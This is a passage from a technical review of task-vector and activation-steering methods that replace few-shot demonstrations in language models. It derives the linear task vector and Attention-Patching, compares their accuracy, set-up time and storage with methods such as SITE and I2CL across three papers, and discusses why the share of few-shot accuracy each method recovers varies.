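Compression into memory tokens still loses detail. In preliminary tests, Khatri and colleagues found that MemCom did worse at translating from languages with little training data, where the model has to look up individual words in the examples. Compression helped little on summarisation, general-knowledge questions and school mathematics, because a prompt with fewer examples already did about as well as the full one.

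## Is one fixed vector enough, or must the correction depend on the query?

MTV and most of the other methods discussed so far insert the same vectors for every query. Demonstrations in a prompt can affect each query differently, so several methods from 2025 and 2026 compute a new correction for each query.

### Two reviews that need opposite corrections

Suppose a model classifies two reviews, and its state after the last layer has only two numbers, the scores for "positive" and "negative". Without demonstrations, "I couldn't find a single fault" gets (1, 2) because "fault" is a negative word, and "Good grief, what a mess" gets (2, 1) because "good" is a positive one. Both answers are wrong. With demonstrations in the prompt, the scores become (4, 2) and (2, 4), so the demonstrations added (3, 0) to the first review's scores and (0, 3) to the second's.

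The mean of these two effects is (1.5, 1.5), which raises both scores equally and changes neither answer. No other fixed vector would work, because the first review needs a push towards "positive" and the second a push towards "negative". A matrix that multiplies each review's own scores can provide both:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2\\ 2 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2\\ 2 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

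This limit is strict only if no layers follow the injection. When a fixed vector is added at a middle layer, the remaining layers process it together with the query's own state, so the same vector can have a different effect on each query.

### The linear task vector

Kwon and colleagues argue that a task vector should lead to the same predictions as the demonstrations it replaces. They measure the mismatch as

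$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot \mid x, Z)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot \mid x, v)\big)\Big]$$

where $Z$ is the set of demonstrations, and the two distributions are the next-token probabilities with the demonstrations and with the vector. They compare only the probabilities of the task's labels. Calculating this distance doesn't require the correct answers to the queries.

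They tested whether the distance tracks accuracy for the function vector, the replaced state, the state vector and I2CL, using four classification datasets, two models and 20 random draws of 30 demonstrations. A lower distance consistently went with higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than −0.6. They calculated each correlation within one method, so the result mainly shows that a method is more accurate on the draws that bring it closer to few-shot prompting. The distance also measures how closely a method imitates few-shot prompting, which is not always the goal. A learned task vector that beats few-shot prompting has to make different predictions, so its distance can't be zero.

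Minimising $d_{\text{NTP}}$ directly would take gradient descent, so Kwon and colleagues look for an easier target. The model turns the last token's final state $h$ into scores by multiplying it by an output matrix $W_{\text{lm}}$, and then turns the scores into probabilities. If $C_1$ is the most that $W_{\text{lm}}$ can stretch a vector, and $C_2$ limits how fast the log probabilities change with the scores, then for any query

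$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; C_2\,\lVert W_{\text{lm}}h_{\text{icl}} - W_{\text{lm}}h_{\text{tv}}\rVert \;\le\; C_1 C_2\,\lVert h_{\text{icl}} - h_{\text{tv}}\rVert$$

Averaging over queries gives

$$d_{\text{NTP}} \le C_1 C_2 \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert h_{\text{icl}} - h_{\text{tv}}\rVert^2}$$

A small error in the hidden state therefore guarantees a small distance. The reverse isn't true, since adding 1.5 to both scores in the example changes the state but not the probabilities.

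The state with the vector is $h_{\text{tv}} = h_{\text{zs}} + v$, where $h_{\text{zs}}$ is the zero-shot state. The ideal vector for a query is therefore $h_{\text{icl}} - h_{\text{zs}}$, but calculating it would require the demonstrations. The linear task vector estimates it as $v = W h_{\text{zs}}$. Kwon and colleagues fit $W$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries:

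$$W^\star = \arg\min_W \sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert h_{\text{icl}}(x_j) - h_{\text{zs}}(x_j) - W h_{\text{zs}}(x_j)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

If the columns of $H$ are the zero-shot states and the columns of $Y$ are the differences, the solution is

$$W^\star = Y H^\top \left(HH^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

The model reads 256 unlabelled queries, each with and without 30 demonstrations. For Llama 3.1 8B, $W$ has almost 17 million entries, far more than 256 queries can determine without the penalty. However, the formula makes every correction a weighted sum of the 256 recorded differences, with weights that depend on how the new query's state compares with the recorded states.

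Fitting took 43 seconds, compared with 28 for the replaced state and 199 for the function vector. Each query needs one extra matrix multiplication, which raised the time per query from 0.0220 to 0.0226 seconds.

Kwon and colleagues also replaced the matrix with a fixed vector (the mean difference) and with a small neural network. On Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot accuracy was 63.5% and few-shot accuracy was 82.7%.

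| Correction at the final layer | Accuracy | $d_{\text{NTP}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 55.7% | 0.694 |
| Linear task vector | 75.2% | 0.147 |
| Two-layer network | 77.7% | 0.132 |

The fixed vector did worse than no vector. At the final layer, it adds the same amount to a label's score on every query, so it can only make the same labels more likely whatever the query. A 16-layer network reached 79.4%, but took about 5.5 times as long to fit as the linear task vector.

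Since the output layer is itself a matrix, the correction can be folded into it:

$$W_{\text{lm}}(h + Wh) = W_{\text{lm}}(I + W)\,h$$

The linear task vector is therefore equivalent to a new output layer. It can use only what the zero-shot state already contains about the query, because nothing earlier in the model changes.

This may explain why it works poorly for longer answers. Kwon and colleagues tried several ways of applying it to translation, summarisation and school mathematics. The best variant for each task recovered between 23% and 29% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot prompting. In mathematics, the best variant reached 28.6% accuracy, compared with 22.3% zero-shot and 49.7% few-shot. A matrix fitted only at the first answer token but applied at every token reduced accuracy to 1.6%.

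### Transfer from a larger model

The matrix can also learn from another model's demonstrations. Kwon and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 72B to improve Qwen 2.5 7B. The two models have hidden states of different lengths, but they share a vocabulary, so the regression can predict scores for tokens instead of hidden states. The matrix takes the small model's zero-shot state and estimates

$$z_{\text{icl}}^{\text{72B}} - z_{\text{zs}}^{\text{7B}}$$

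which is the difference between the large model's few-shot scores and the small model's zero-shot scores. New queries then need only the small model.

Across eight classification datasets, with ten demonstrations in most tasks, the small model averaged 73.57% accuracy with its own linear task vector and 80.00% with the transferred one. The large model scored 79.96% with its own vector. The small model scored 80.61% with few-shot prompting, so the transferred vector worked roughly as well as putting the demonstrations in the prompt.

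The small model also took on the large one's weaknesses. The transfer raised its accuracy in telling subjective sentences from objective ones from 66.5% to 90.2%, on a task where the large model scored 95.8% with demonstrations. But it lowered the small model's accuracy in classifying question types from 84.3% to 71.2%. On that task, the large model did worse than the small one when both had demonstrations (75.4% against 87.0%). This looks like distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs.

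### Attention-Patching

Woo and colleagues make the correction inside every layer, at every token. Their method, Attention-Patching, starts from what demonstrations do to one attention head. Let $o_t$ be the head's output at token $t$ without demonstrations. When demonstrations are present, the token gives them a share $\lambda_t$ of its attention and reads the average value $r_t$ from them. It gives the rest to the query's own tokens, from which it now reads $\tilde o_t$. The head's output changes by

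$$\lambda_t r_t \;-\; \lambda_t o_t \;+\; (1-\lambda_t)(\tilde o_t - o_t)$$

The first term is what attention to the demonstrations adds to the token, and the second is the resulting reduction in its attention to the query. The third arises because earlier layers have changed the query's tokens. All three can vary between tokens and queries. The second is also proportional to the output the head would have had without the demonstrations, and a fixed vector cannot express that dependence.

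A layer joins its heads' outputs into one vector $z_t$ and computes $W_O z_t + b$. Woo and colleagues approximate the demonstrations' effect on this result as

$$\delta_t \approx \Delta W z_t + \Delta b$$

so that the patched layer computes

$$(W_O + \Delta W)\,z_t + (b + \Delta b)$$

For example, if $z$ were a single number and the demonstrations added 2 when $z = 1$ but subtracted 2 when $z = 3$, then $\Delta W = -2$ and $\Delta b = 4$ would fit both cases exactly. The mean effect is zero, so adding it as a fixed correction would do nothing.

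Ridge regression gives $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$ for each layer without gradient descent. For classification, the fit uses five demonstrations and 25 further labelled examples per class. A single strength setting, chosen using 100 more labelled examples, scales all the patches before they are added to the model's weights.

They tested the two parts of the patch on 12 classification tasks with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which scored 78.6% few-shot.

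| Part of the patch | Average | News topics | Entailment | Physical common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 73.5% | 58.8% | 67.9% | 75.6% |
| Fixed part only, $\Delta b$ | 72.8% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 75.8% |
| Input-dependent part only, $\Delta W z_t$ | 80.6% | 85.7% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Both | 80.7% | 85.8% | 79.6% | 75.8% |

On these tasks, the input-dependent part accounts for essentially all of the patch's effect. Tests of the ridge penalty also support this, because as the penalty grows, $\Delta W$ shrinks towards zero and the patch approaches a fixed vector. Multiplying the penalty by 10 lowered average accuracy from 80.7% to 79.6%, and multiplying it by 100 lowered accuracy to 76.9%.

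The matrix can also be viewed as a set of steering vectors. Singular value decomposition rewrites the input-dependent part as

$$\Delta W z_t = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i^\top z_t)\,v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, but the amount added along it depends on $z_t$ and can be negative. When Woo and colleagues removed all of these directions and kept only the $\Delta b$ from the full fit, accuracy was 73.0%. As they restored the directions, accuracy rose to 80.7% and the correction became less similar to the fixed vector.

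The patches also depend on one another. Patching a quarter of the layers at a time gave between 72.5% and 76.0%, so most of the improvement came from patching all of them together. (The strength setting was the one chosen for the full patch, which may have put the partial patches at a disadvantage.)

### Longer answers and cost

Attention-Patching works much better than the linear task vector for longer answers. Woo and colleagues recorded the demonstrations' effect from prompts of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, using 32 calibration examples. The table averages results over five prompt lengths for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Mathematics is scored by accuracy, translation by COMET (a learned measure of quality), and the other two tasks by word overlap with a reference text.

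| Method | School mathematics | Korean translation | News summaries | Sentences from given words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.4 | 47.3 | 16.8 | 45.8 |
| ICV | 52.3 | 46.5 | 16.9 | 46.1 |
| Linear task vector | 41.5 | 45.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| SITE | 69.4 | 57.1 | 16.9 | 49.2 |
| Attention-Patching | 70.3 | 76.5 | 22.8 | 55.9 |
| Many-shot prompt | 70.3 | 79.1 | 24.9 | 56.6 |

SITE nearly matches Attention-Patching on mathematics but falls far behind on translation. Some of that gap may arise because SITE injects stored activations only once, while Attention-Patching corrects every token. But the ICV also changes every token and hardly improves on zero-shot prompting, so changing every token isn't enough by itself.

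Longer prompts helped mainly with summaries. The many-shot score rose from 22.1 with 1,000 tokens to 26.2 with 16,000, and the Attention-Patching score rose from 21.1 to 24.1. SITE's score stayed at about 17.

Results on other models were less consistent. On mathematics with 4,000-token prompts, Gemma 2 27B scored 79.8% zero-shot, 82.2% with Attention-Patching and 88.1% with the demonstrations, so patching recovered 29% of the demonstrations' gain. Qwen 3.5 0.8B scored 29.3% with a patch from 1,000-token prompts but only 20.1% with one from 16,000-token prompts. With the 16,000-token demonstrations in context, it scored 31.5%.

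A query to the patched model takes about as much computation as a zero-shot query, because the patched matrices are the same size as the originals. Prompting with the demonstrations took about 10 times as much computation as zero-shot at 1,000 tokens and 269 times as much at 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, the first word of the answer also took 123 times as long to appear. The ICV raised the delay before the first word by almost half at every length, because it adds a vector and rescales the state at each layer and token.

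Storing the demonstrations' keys and values in advance would avoid most of the repeated computation, so it is a fairer baseline. Against this baseline, Attention-Patching made up for its calibration time after about 25 queries with 8,000-token prompts and 9 queries with 16,000-token prompts, while shorter prompts needed more queries.

The patches take up far more space than fixed vectors. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,072 numbers, so a full set of matrices has about 264 million entries, while a set of fixed vectors, one per layer, has 86,016. A server that handles many tasks at once would also have to keep a different set of weights for each task.

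### Corrections from a second network

The linear task vector and Attention-Patching must be refit for every task. Two other methods each train one network on several tasks, and that network produces the correction for each query.

In *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) use GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, to compute new vectors for each query. GPT-2 encodes the query as 768 numbers, which a trained matrix expands into one vector for each layer of the large model. These vectors are added to the last token's states in the large model, which stays frozen. The researchers train GPT-2 and the matrix together on correct answers, using 90 examples from each of 20 tasks.

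On those tasks, Llama 3 8B averaged 62.1%, compared with 31.1% zero-shot and 55.2% with 16 demonstrations. On five tasks that were not in the training data, it averaged 63.4%, compared with 39.9% zero-shot, 52.0% with LoRA and 56.4% with demonstrations selected for their similarity to the query. It did worse on mathematics, where similar worked examples helped more.

These gains don't show how much the vector needs to vary within a task. GPT-2 also has to identify the task from the query, and a separate fixed vector for each task, trained on the same answers, might have done as well. Kang and colleagues tested I2CL with a separate context vector for each dataset, and it averaged 43.3%. But those vectors came from recorded activations, and all the datasets shared one set of coefficients. They also found that injecting their query-tailored vectors into only the first third of the layers kept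 accuracy at 60.5%, while injecting into only the last third lowered it to 32.6%. Even vectors tailored to the query evidently need later layers to process them.

Kang and colleagues also offer a proof that their method is as expressive as LoRA of the same rank. But they build one of the two LoRA matrices from the current query's activations, while real LoRA matrices stay the same for every query. The proof therefore shows only that LoRA could reproduce the correction for any one query, not that the same matrices could reproduce the corrections for all queries.

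In-Context Routing changes where the model attends. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Implicit In-Context Learning with Attention Routing* (a different group from the one behind I2CL), run few-shot prompts from several datasets and record the last token's query and key vectors. The main directions of variation at each layer form two matrices, $U_q$ and $U_k$. On a new zero-shot prompt, the method adds the following to each head's attention scores:

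$$\gamma(x)\,(Q U_q)\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha(x))\,(K U_k)^\top$$

$Q$ and $K$ contain the prompt's own query and key vectors. A small trained network takes the prompt $x$ as input and outputs $\alpha(x)$, the strength of each direction, and $\gamma(x)$, the strength for each head. The added score for a pair of tokens depends on both of them, whereas the score that an injected task vector adds in the next layer does not.

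The network trains on correct answers, with extra terms that discourage uncertain predictions and favour using few directions and heads. Li and colleagues report that it consistently beat earlier vector methods on five datasets from the training tasks and seven others. On the unfamiliar datasets it did not reduce accuracy, whereas the earlier methods sometimes did. (The 2026 version of the paper has the title *Train Once, Reuse Everywhere*.)

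### When is a fitted matrix still a task vector?

Kwon and colleagues call $W h_{\text{zs}}$ a task vector, which is accurate for a single query. But they store the matrix $W$ for the task, and the vector it produces changes with every query. The name would still be accurate if the corrections for different queries were so similar that their average could replace the matrix with little loss. Neither method meets that standard, since using the average correction lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 55.7% for the linear task vector and from 80.7% to 72.8% for Attention-Patching. Attention-Patching is better described as a weight update, like LoRA but without gradient descent.

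SITE is a borderline case because its stored activations $t$ and weights $\alpha$ are fixed, but the change it makes to a head's output $o$ is $\alpha(t - o)$, which depends on the query. Replacing a hidden state, as Hendel and colleagues did, is the extreme case with $\alpha = 1$. It seems reasonable to still call these task-vector methods, since everything they store about the task itself is a vector.

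### Why fixed vectors can still do well

Both ablations seem to contradict the results of Yang and colleagues, whose fixed vectors beat eight-shot prompting on Llama 3.1 8B. The most likely explanation is that the vectors were made for different purposes. The fixed vectors in the ablations are averages of the demonstrations' effects, so they imitate those effects as closely as a fixed vector can, measured by squared error. Yang and colleagues trained theirs to produce correct answers, which can lead to a very different vector.

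Fixed vectors also had less room to improve results in the ablations. Kwon and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the task's labels, so their scores don't measure whether a vector makes the model answer with a label at all. Woo and colleagues' model already answered most queries correctly zero-shot. In Yang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, Llama 3 70B seldom used the expected words without help. A fixed vector is well suited to correcting that because every query needs the same set of labels.

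SITE is further evidence that fixed activations can work well when training determines where they are used. In *Soft Injection of Task Embeddings Outperforms Prompt-Based In-Context Learning*, Park and Rhee (2025) build the stored activations once, reuse them for every query, and still beat few-shot prompting. In Woo and colleagues' own comparison, SITE averaged 77.9% on the tasks where the fixed part of Attention-Patching scored 72.8%.

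A correction that depends on the query seems necessary to reproduce what demonstrations do inside the model, but not to reach high accuracy on tasks with short answers. The evidence that it helps is stronger for translation and summarisation, where Attention-Patching came much closer to many-shot prompting than SITE or the ICV did. To test this directly, one could train only $\Delta b$ on correct answers, using the same layers, tokens and examples as the full patch.

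## How much of few-shot accuracy does each method recover in side-by-side tests?

Most of the accuracies quoted so far come from papers that used different models, prompts and test questions, so they can't be ranked directly. Three papers each tested several methods under the same conditions. Each also introduced its own method: Kwon and colleagues the linear task vector, Park and colleagues SITE, and Woo and colleagues Attention-Patching.

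### What each test gave the methods

Kwon and colleagues tested the methods on eight classification datasets, including film-review sentiment, news topics and hate speech. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, one of their five models. The few-shot prompt had up to 30 demonstrations, divided equally among the labels. They gave the function vector, the replaced state and the state vector 32 further labelled examples each for choosing layers, and gave the linear task vector 256 unlabelled queries. They used I2CL's default coefficients in the main test. Only the task's labels counted as possible answers.

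Park and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B, with ten demonstrations per prompt. Their main test covered 57 short tasks, such as translating a word or picking the only verb in a list, and they added three harder benchmarks. The methods that need fitting could use each task's training set. An answer counted as correct only if the model's output began with the correct text.

Woo and colleagues tested five models on 12 classification datasets, with five demonstrations per label in the few-shot prompt. Attention-Patching used 25 more labelled examples per label, plus 100 in total to set its strength. On the question-type dataset, which has six labels, the few-shot prompt therefore contained 30 labelled examples, and Attention-Patching used 250 more.

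### The recovered shares

In the first of these tests, the linear task vector raised average accuracy from 63.48% to 75.46%, and few-shot prompting reached 82.66%. Its recovered share is

$$\frac{75.46 - 63.48}{82.66 - 63.48} = \frac{11.98}{19.18} \approx 62\%$$

The table gives average accuracies in per cent, with recovered shares in brackets. The eight-dataset column comes from Kwon and colleagues, the 57-task column from Park and colleagues, and the three 12-dataset columns from Woo and colleagues. A negative share means the model did worse with the method than with no help.

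| Method | 8 datasets, Llama 3.1 8B | 57 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B | 12 datasets, Llama 3.2 3B | 12 datasets, Gemma 2 27B | 12 datasets, Qwen 3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.5 | 9.9 | 73.5 | 82.2 | 61.0 |
| Few-shot | 82.7 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Function vector | 66.8 (17%) | 33.2 (35%) | 73.5 (0%) | 85.0 (49%) | 56.9 (−55%) |
| Replaced state | 70.8 (38%) | 59.1 (74%) | 71.3 (−43%) | 81.5 (−12%) | 66.0 (67%) |
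| State vector | 70.4 (36%) | – | – | – | – |
| ICV | – | – | 74.5 (20%) | 82.2 (0%) | 60.4 (−8%) |
| Iterative Vectors | – | 42.5 (49%) | 72.6 (−18%) | 86.3 (72%) | 70.1 (121%) |
| Multimodal Task Vectors | – | 73.2 (95%) | – | – | – |
| LIVE | – | 23.3 (20%) | – | – | – |
| I2CL, default | 66.4 (15%) | – | – | – | – |
| I2CL, calibrated | 71.8 (44%) | 79.9 (105%) | 74.6 (22%) | 82.7 (9%) | 64.9 (52%) |
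| Linear task vector | 75.5 (62%) | – | 76.6 (61%) | 85.9 (65%) | 64.3 (44%) |
| SITE | – | 90.0 (120%) | 77.9 (86%) | 85.1 (51%) | 69.4 (112%) |
| Attention-Patching | – | – | 80.7 (141%) | 87.3 (89%) | 70.4 (125%) |
| Prompt tuning | – | 75.1 (97%) | – | – | – |
| LoRA | – | 86.8 (115%) | 77.1 (71%) | 86.9 (82%) | 62.8 (24%) |

The share of few-shot accuracy recovered varies widely even within one paper. In tests by Woo and colleagues, the function vector recovered 92% on Mistral 7B and 49% on Gemma 2 27B, and it made Qwen 3.5 0.8B worse.

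### Why the zero-shot score matters so much

All three papers include AG News, a news-topic dataset, and the results on it show how much the recovered share depends on zero-shot accuracy. Park and colleagues measured 0.4% zero-shot and 81.0% few-shot accuracy for Mistral 7B. Woo and colleagues measured 76.6% and 83.5% for the instruction-tuned version. SITE reached almost the same accuracy in both tests, 88.9% and 89.4%, but its recovered share was 110% in the first and 186% in the second.

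Instruction tuning may explain part of the difference in zero-shot scores, but the prompts probably explain more. Park and colleagues put the article between "Q:" and "A:", which doesn't indicate that the answer should be a topic. The other prompt specifies that the answer is a type of news and comes with a fixed set of candidate labels. Much of the accuracy a method recovers on the 57 tasks therefore comes from producing the right kind of answer, while in the other two papers most of the gain has to come from choosing the right label.

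The shares for Llama 3.2 3B are the least stable in the table. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy is only 5.1 points, so a one-point difference in accuracy changes the share by about 20 points. The same difference changes the share by about 5 points in Kwon and colleagues' test and 1.5 points on the 57 tasks.

One of the 12 datasets, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, has a large effect on the Llama 3.2 3B column. Demonstrations lowered accuracy on it from 66.9% to 50.7%. Without it, Attention-Patching's share falls from 141% to 108% and SITE's from 86% to 67%. The scores on this dataset are also suspicious, because SITE got 68.4% in every run and Iterative Vectors got 31.6%. These add up to 100%, so each method probably gave a single answer to every question, with SITE giving the more common one.

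### Tuning and labelled data

In Kwon and colleagues' ranking of five methods on Llama 3.1 8B, I2CL came last with its default coefficients but would have come second with calibrated ones. On Llama 2, calibrated I2CL beat the linear task vector by 77.3% to 71.2% on the 7B model and by 80.5% to 79.5% on the 13B model.

Extra labels help the older methods too, though less. When Kwon and colleagues gave every method the same 256 queries, with labels for all but the linear task vector, the replaced state rose from 70.8% to 72.3% and the state vector from 70.4% to 72.6%. The function vector gained only a quarter of a point. The linear task vector still led, but its lead shrank from 4.7 points to 2.9.

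More demonstrations in the recorded prompts did not help the replaced state. Going from 10 to 50 demonstrations raised few-shot accuracy from 81.8% to 85.0% and the linear task vector's accuracy from 74.9% to 77.1%, while the replaced state's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.4%. The replaced state's recovered share fell from 35% to 27%, mostly because few-shot accuracy rose. Papers that use longer prompts will tend to report lower shares for such a method, even if the method's accuracy is unchanged.

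### Which tasks produce the gains?

Park and colleagues' individual scores for Mistral 7B show where SITE's lead over ten-shot prompting comes from. On the 28 tasks where the answer appears in the query, such as picking the only verb in a list, SITE averaged 91.1% and ten-shot prompting 73.5%. The gains were widespread, with SITE ahead on 26 of the 28. On the other 29 tasks, SITE averaged 84.2% and ten-shot prompting 73.8%, but five tasks about letters account for nearly all of that difference:

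| Task | Ten-shot | SITE |
|---|---|---|
| Give the letter that follows a word's first letter in the alphabet | 5.3% | 98.8% |
| Give a word's second letter as a capital | 27.9% | 96.4% |
| Give a word's last letter as a capital | 33.9% | 86.6% |
| Give a word's last letter in lower case | 49.1% | 95.3% |
| Count the letters in a word | 31.6% | 63.7% |

Together these gains account for 10.1 points of SITE's 10.4-point average lead across the 29 tasks. Ten demonstrations seem too few for the model to work out the letter rules, and training on more answers supplies the missing information. The prompt usually works well already on the remaining 24 tasks, and SITE scored lower than the prompt on 12 of them. The losses were often small, but they were larger on English to German (63.2% against 74.0%) and commonsense questions (59.0% against 70.8%).

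The methods rank differently again on numerical tasks. Kwon and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to predict the output of a linear function from 30 examples and measured the mean squared error. Few-shot prompting had the lowest error (3.97), followed by the linear task vector (5.13), the function vector (5.23), default I2CL (5.29), the state vector (5.35) and the replaced state (5.97). Compared with classification, the replaced state fell from second to last and the function vector rose from fourth to second. A second test with a non-linear function gave the same order with smaller differences.

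Park and colleagues' harder benchmarks are ANLI, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. Besides LoRA and prompt tuning, they tested (IA)³, a fine-tuning method that trains vectors to rescale a model's activations.

| Method | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| Ten-shot | 44.0% | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Function vector | 0.0% | 1.1% | 17.8% |
| Replaced state | 33.2% | 31.6% | 42.0% |
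| Iterative Vectors | 31.5% | 9.8% | 26.3% |
| Multimodal Task Vectors | 34.7% | 34.1% | 42.5% |
| LIVE | 0.0% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| I2CL | 28.0% | 27.1% | 50.6% |
| SITE | 47.3% | 38.8% | 58.0% |
| Prompt tuning | 33.2% | 10.6% | 33.5% |
| (IA)³ | 47.0% | 40.9% | 60.3% |
| LoRA | 45.8% | 41.0% | 60.4% |

The recovered share is misleading on ANLI. Replacing the state gave 33.2% accuracy, which counts as 75% of the gap because the model scored zero without help. But ANLI has three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33%. The model apparently learned the labels from the vector, but nothing about which one to choose. The same is true of prompt tuning and nearly true of Multimodal Task Vectors.

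I2CL beat the replaced state by 21 points on the 57 short tasks but trailed it by more than 4 points on both ANLI and MMLU-Pro. SITE was the only vector method to beat ten-shot prompting on all three benchmarks. LoRA scored about two points higher than SITE on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard but trained over 3,000 times as many parameters. Park and colleagues suggest that recorded activations may have too little capacity for tasks that need complex reasoning or expert knowledge.

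### How well did each team run its rivals?

Each paper's own method has the highest average among the vector methods in its main comparison. It is reasonable for researchers to publish methods that work, but they also know their own method best and have more reason to tune it.

Some baselines look weak. For the function vector, Park and colleagues reused the settings published for Llama 2 7B because Llama 3.1 8B has the same number of layers and heads, but the best heads and layer could easily differ between the two models. LIVE scored 23.3% on the 57 tasks, although Peng and colleagues had found it could beat a 32-shot prompt. They trained it on thousands of examples, while many of the 57 tasks have a few hundred at most, so a lack of training data is the most likely reason for its low score.

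Woo and colleagues trained LoRA for one pass over 25 examples per label, in batches of four. For a dataset with two labels, that is 50 examples and only 13 updates. With this training, LoRA recovered only 24% of few-shot accuracy on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. This is weak evidence of how well it would do with more training on the same examples. Kwon and colleagues instead trained LoRA to imitate the hidden states of the few-shot prompt. It was less accurate than the linear task vector with 10 demonstrations and more accurate with 30 or 50, but took about three times as long to fit.

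Results from a rival team are therefore better evidence than those in a method's own paper, and rival teams have tested two of the newer methods. The linear task vector did well in these tests, recovering between 61% and 85% of few-shot accuracy on the five models Kwon and colleagues used, and between 44% and 82% on the five different models Woo and colleagues used.

SITE does less well as a replacement for demonstrations. Park and colleagues found that it beat ten-shot prompting on the 57 tasks by 10 to 14 points with each of 12 models, but in Woo and colleagues' tests it beat few-shot prompting on only one model out of five. This fits the Mistral scores, where SITE gained most on letter puzzles and on picking words from lists, because the 12 datasets contain neither kind of task. Attention-Patching came within about two points of few-shot prompting, above or below, on all five models, but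 Woo and colleagues were testing their own method.

### Conclusions that hold in all three papers

The two original methods, the function vector and the replaced state, never matched few-shot prompting on average. This held for all five models tested by Kwon and colleagues, all four benchmarks used by Park and colleagues, and all five models tested by Woo and colleagues.

The most accurate vector method always fitted head weights, coefficients or a matrix to the task, rather than only choosing a layer. This fitting does not always require labels, since the linear task vector uses none for its queries. But fitting does not guarantee a good result. Calibrated I2CL recovered only 9% on Gemma 2 27B, less than the function vector did.

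The papers do not support a finer ranking. For instance, the replaced state had a higher classification average than the function vector on all five of Kwon and colleagues' models and scored higher on all four of Park and colleagues' benchmarks. But it scored lower than the function vector on both numerical tasks and on three of Woo and colleagues' five models. SITE and the linear task vector were compared only in Woo and colleagues' tests, where SITE scored higher on four models and slightly lower on Gemma 2 27B.

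### Set-up time and time per query

Vector methods save time on each query but take time to set up. Kwon and colleagues report set-up time and time per query separately. Park and colleagues report only total times, for 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 news articles, but we can estimate both from these. SITE took 22 minutes for 1,000 articles and 172 minutes for 10,000, so the extra 9,000 took 150 minutes, or one second each. At that rate, processing the first 1,000 took about 16.7 minutes, and set-up took the other 5.3.

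Dividing the set-up time by the time saved per query gives the number of queries after which a method is faster overall than the few-shot prompt. For the linear task vector this is

$$\frac{42.7}{0.2238 - 0.0226} \approx 210$$

Kwon and colleagues' times, with 30 demonstrations in the few-shot prompt, give:

| Method | Set-up | Per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | – | 0.022 s | – |
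| Few-shot | – | 0.224 s | – |
| I2CL, default | 1.3 s | 0.025 s | 7 |
| Replaced state | 28 s | 0.024 s | 140 |
| State vector | 28 s | 0.029 s | 140 |
| Linear task vector | 43 s | 0.023 s | 210 |
| Function vector | 199 s | 0.061 s | 1,230 |

Park and colleagues' times, with ten demonstrations, give:

| Method | Set-up | Per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | – | 0.94 s | – |
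| Few-shot | – | 1.49 s | – |
| SITE | 5.3 min | 1.00 s | 650 |
| LoRA | 6.2 min | 0.99 s | 740 |
| I2CL, calibrated | 13 min | 0.99 s | 1,610 |
| Multimodal Task Vectors | 10 min | 1.91 s | Never |
| Function vector | 254 min | 0.94 s | 28,000 |

The absolute times can't be compared between the tables. In one test the model picks a label from a single prediction, and in the other it writes out an answer, which probably accounts for most of the 0.94 seconds. The time spent writing also makes the few-shot prompt look less slow in the second table, where it takes 1.6 times as long as zero-shot instead of 10 times.

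Implementation also greatly affects the measured times. Both tables include the function vector on Llama 3.1 8B, but one team set it up in just over three minutes and the other in more than four hours. Scoring heads is slow, and the time it takes depends on how many prompts and tasks the experimenter uses. Adding one vector should take almost no time, so the 0.061 seconds per query in the first table probably reflects inefficient code. Park and colleagues say the same of Multimodal Task Vectors, which ran only slightly slower than SITE after they improved the code.

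With the code fixed, all these methods answer a query about as quickly as zero-shot prompting. Woo and colleagues found that Attention-Patching also took only 0.99 to 1.00 times as long as zero-shot prompting to produce the first word. Few-shot prompting took 4.75 times as long, even with 1,000 tokens of demonstrations.

The methods would need more queries to break even against a few-shot prompt whose keys and values are already in memory, although Attention-Patching needed only about 25 with an 8,000-token prompt. At that length, the time saved per query soon makes up for even a slow set-up. But the plain few-shot prompt is faster than any method in the second table when there are ten short demonstrations and a few hundred queries.

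The methods with fixed activations take less storage. SITE needs about half a megabyte per task for Llama 3.1 8B. At the same precision, the linear task vector's matrix for that model takes about 67 megabytes, and a full set of Attention-Patching matrices for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B takes about a gigabyte.

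## Do task vectors reduce sensitivity to the choice, order and format of examples?

Average accuracy does not show how much a method's results depend on choices made in building the prompt or the vector. For the capitals task, these choices include which countries to show, their order, and the template, such as "France → Paris" or "Q: What is the capital of France? A: Paris". For classification, they also include the wording of the labels, such as "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad".

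Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that reordering the same examples in a few-shot prompt could lower a model's accuracy from near the best published results to the level of random guessing. An order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another.

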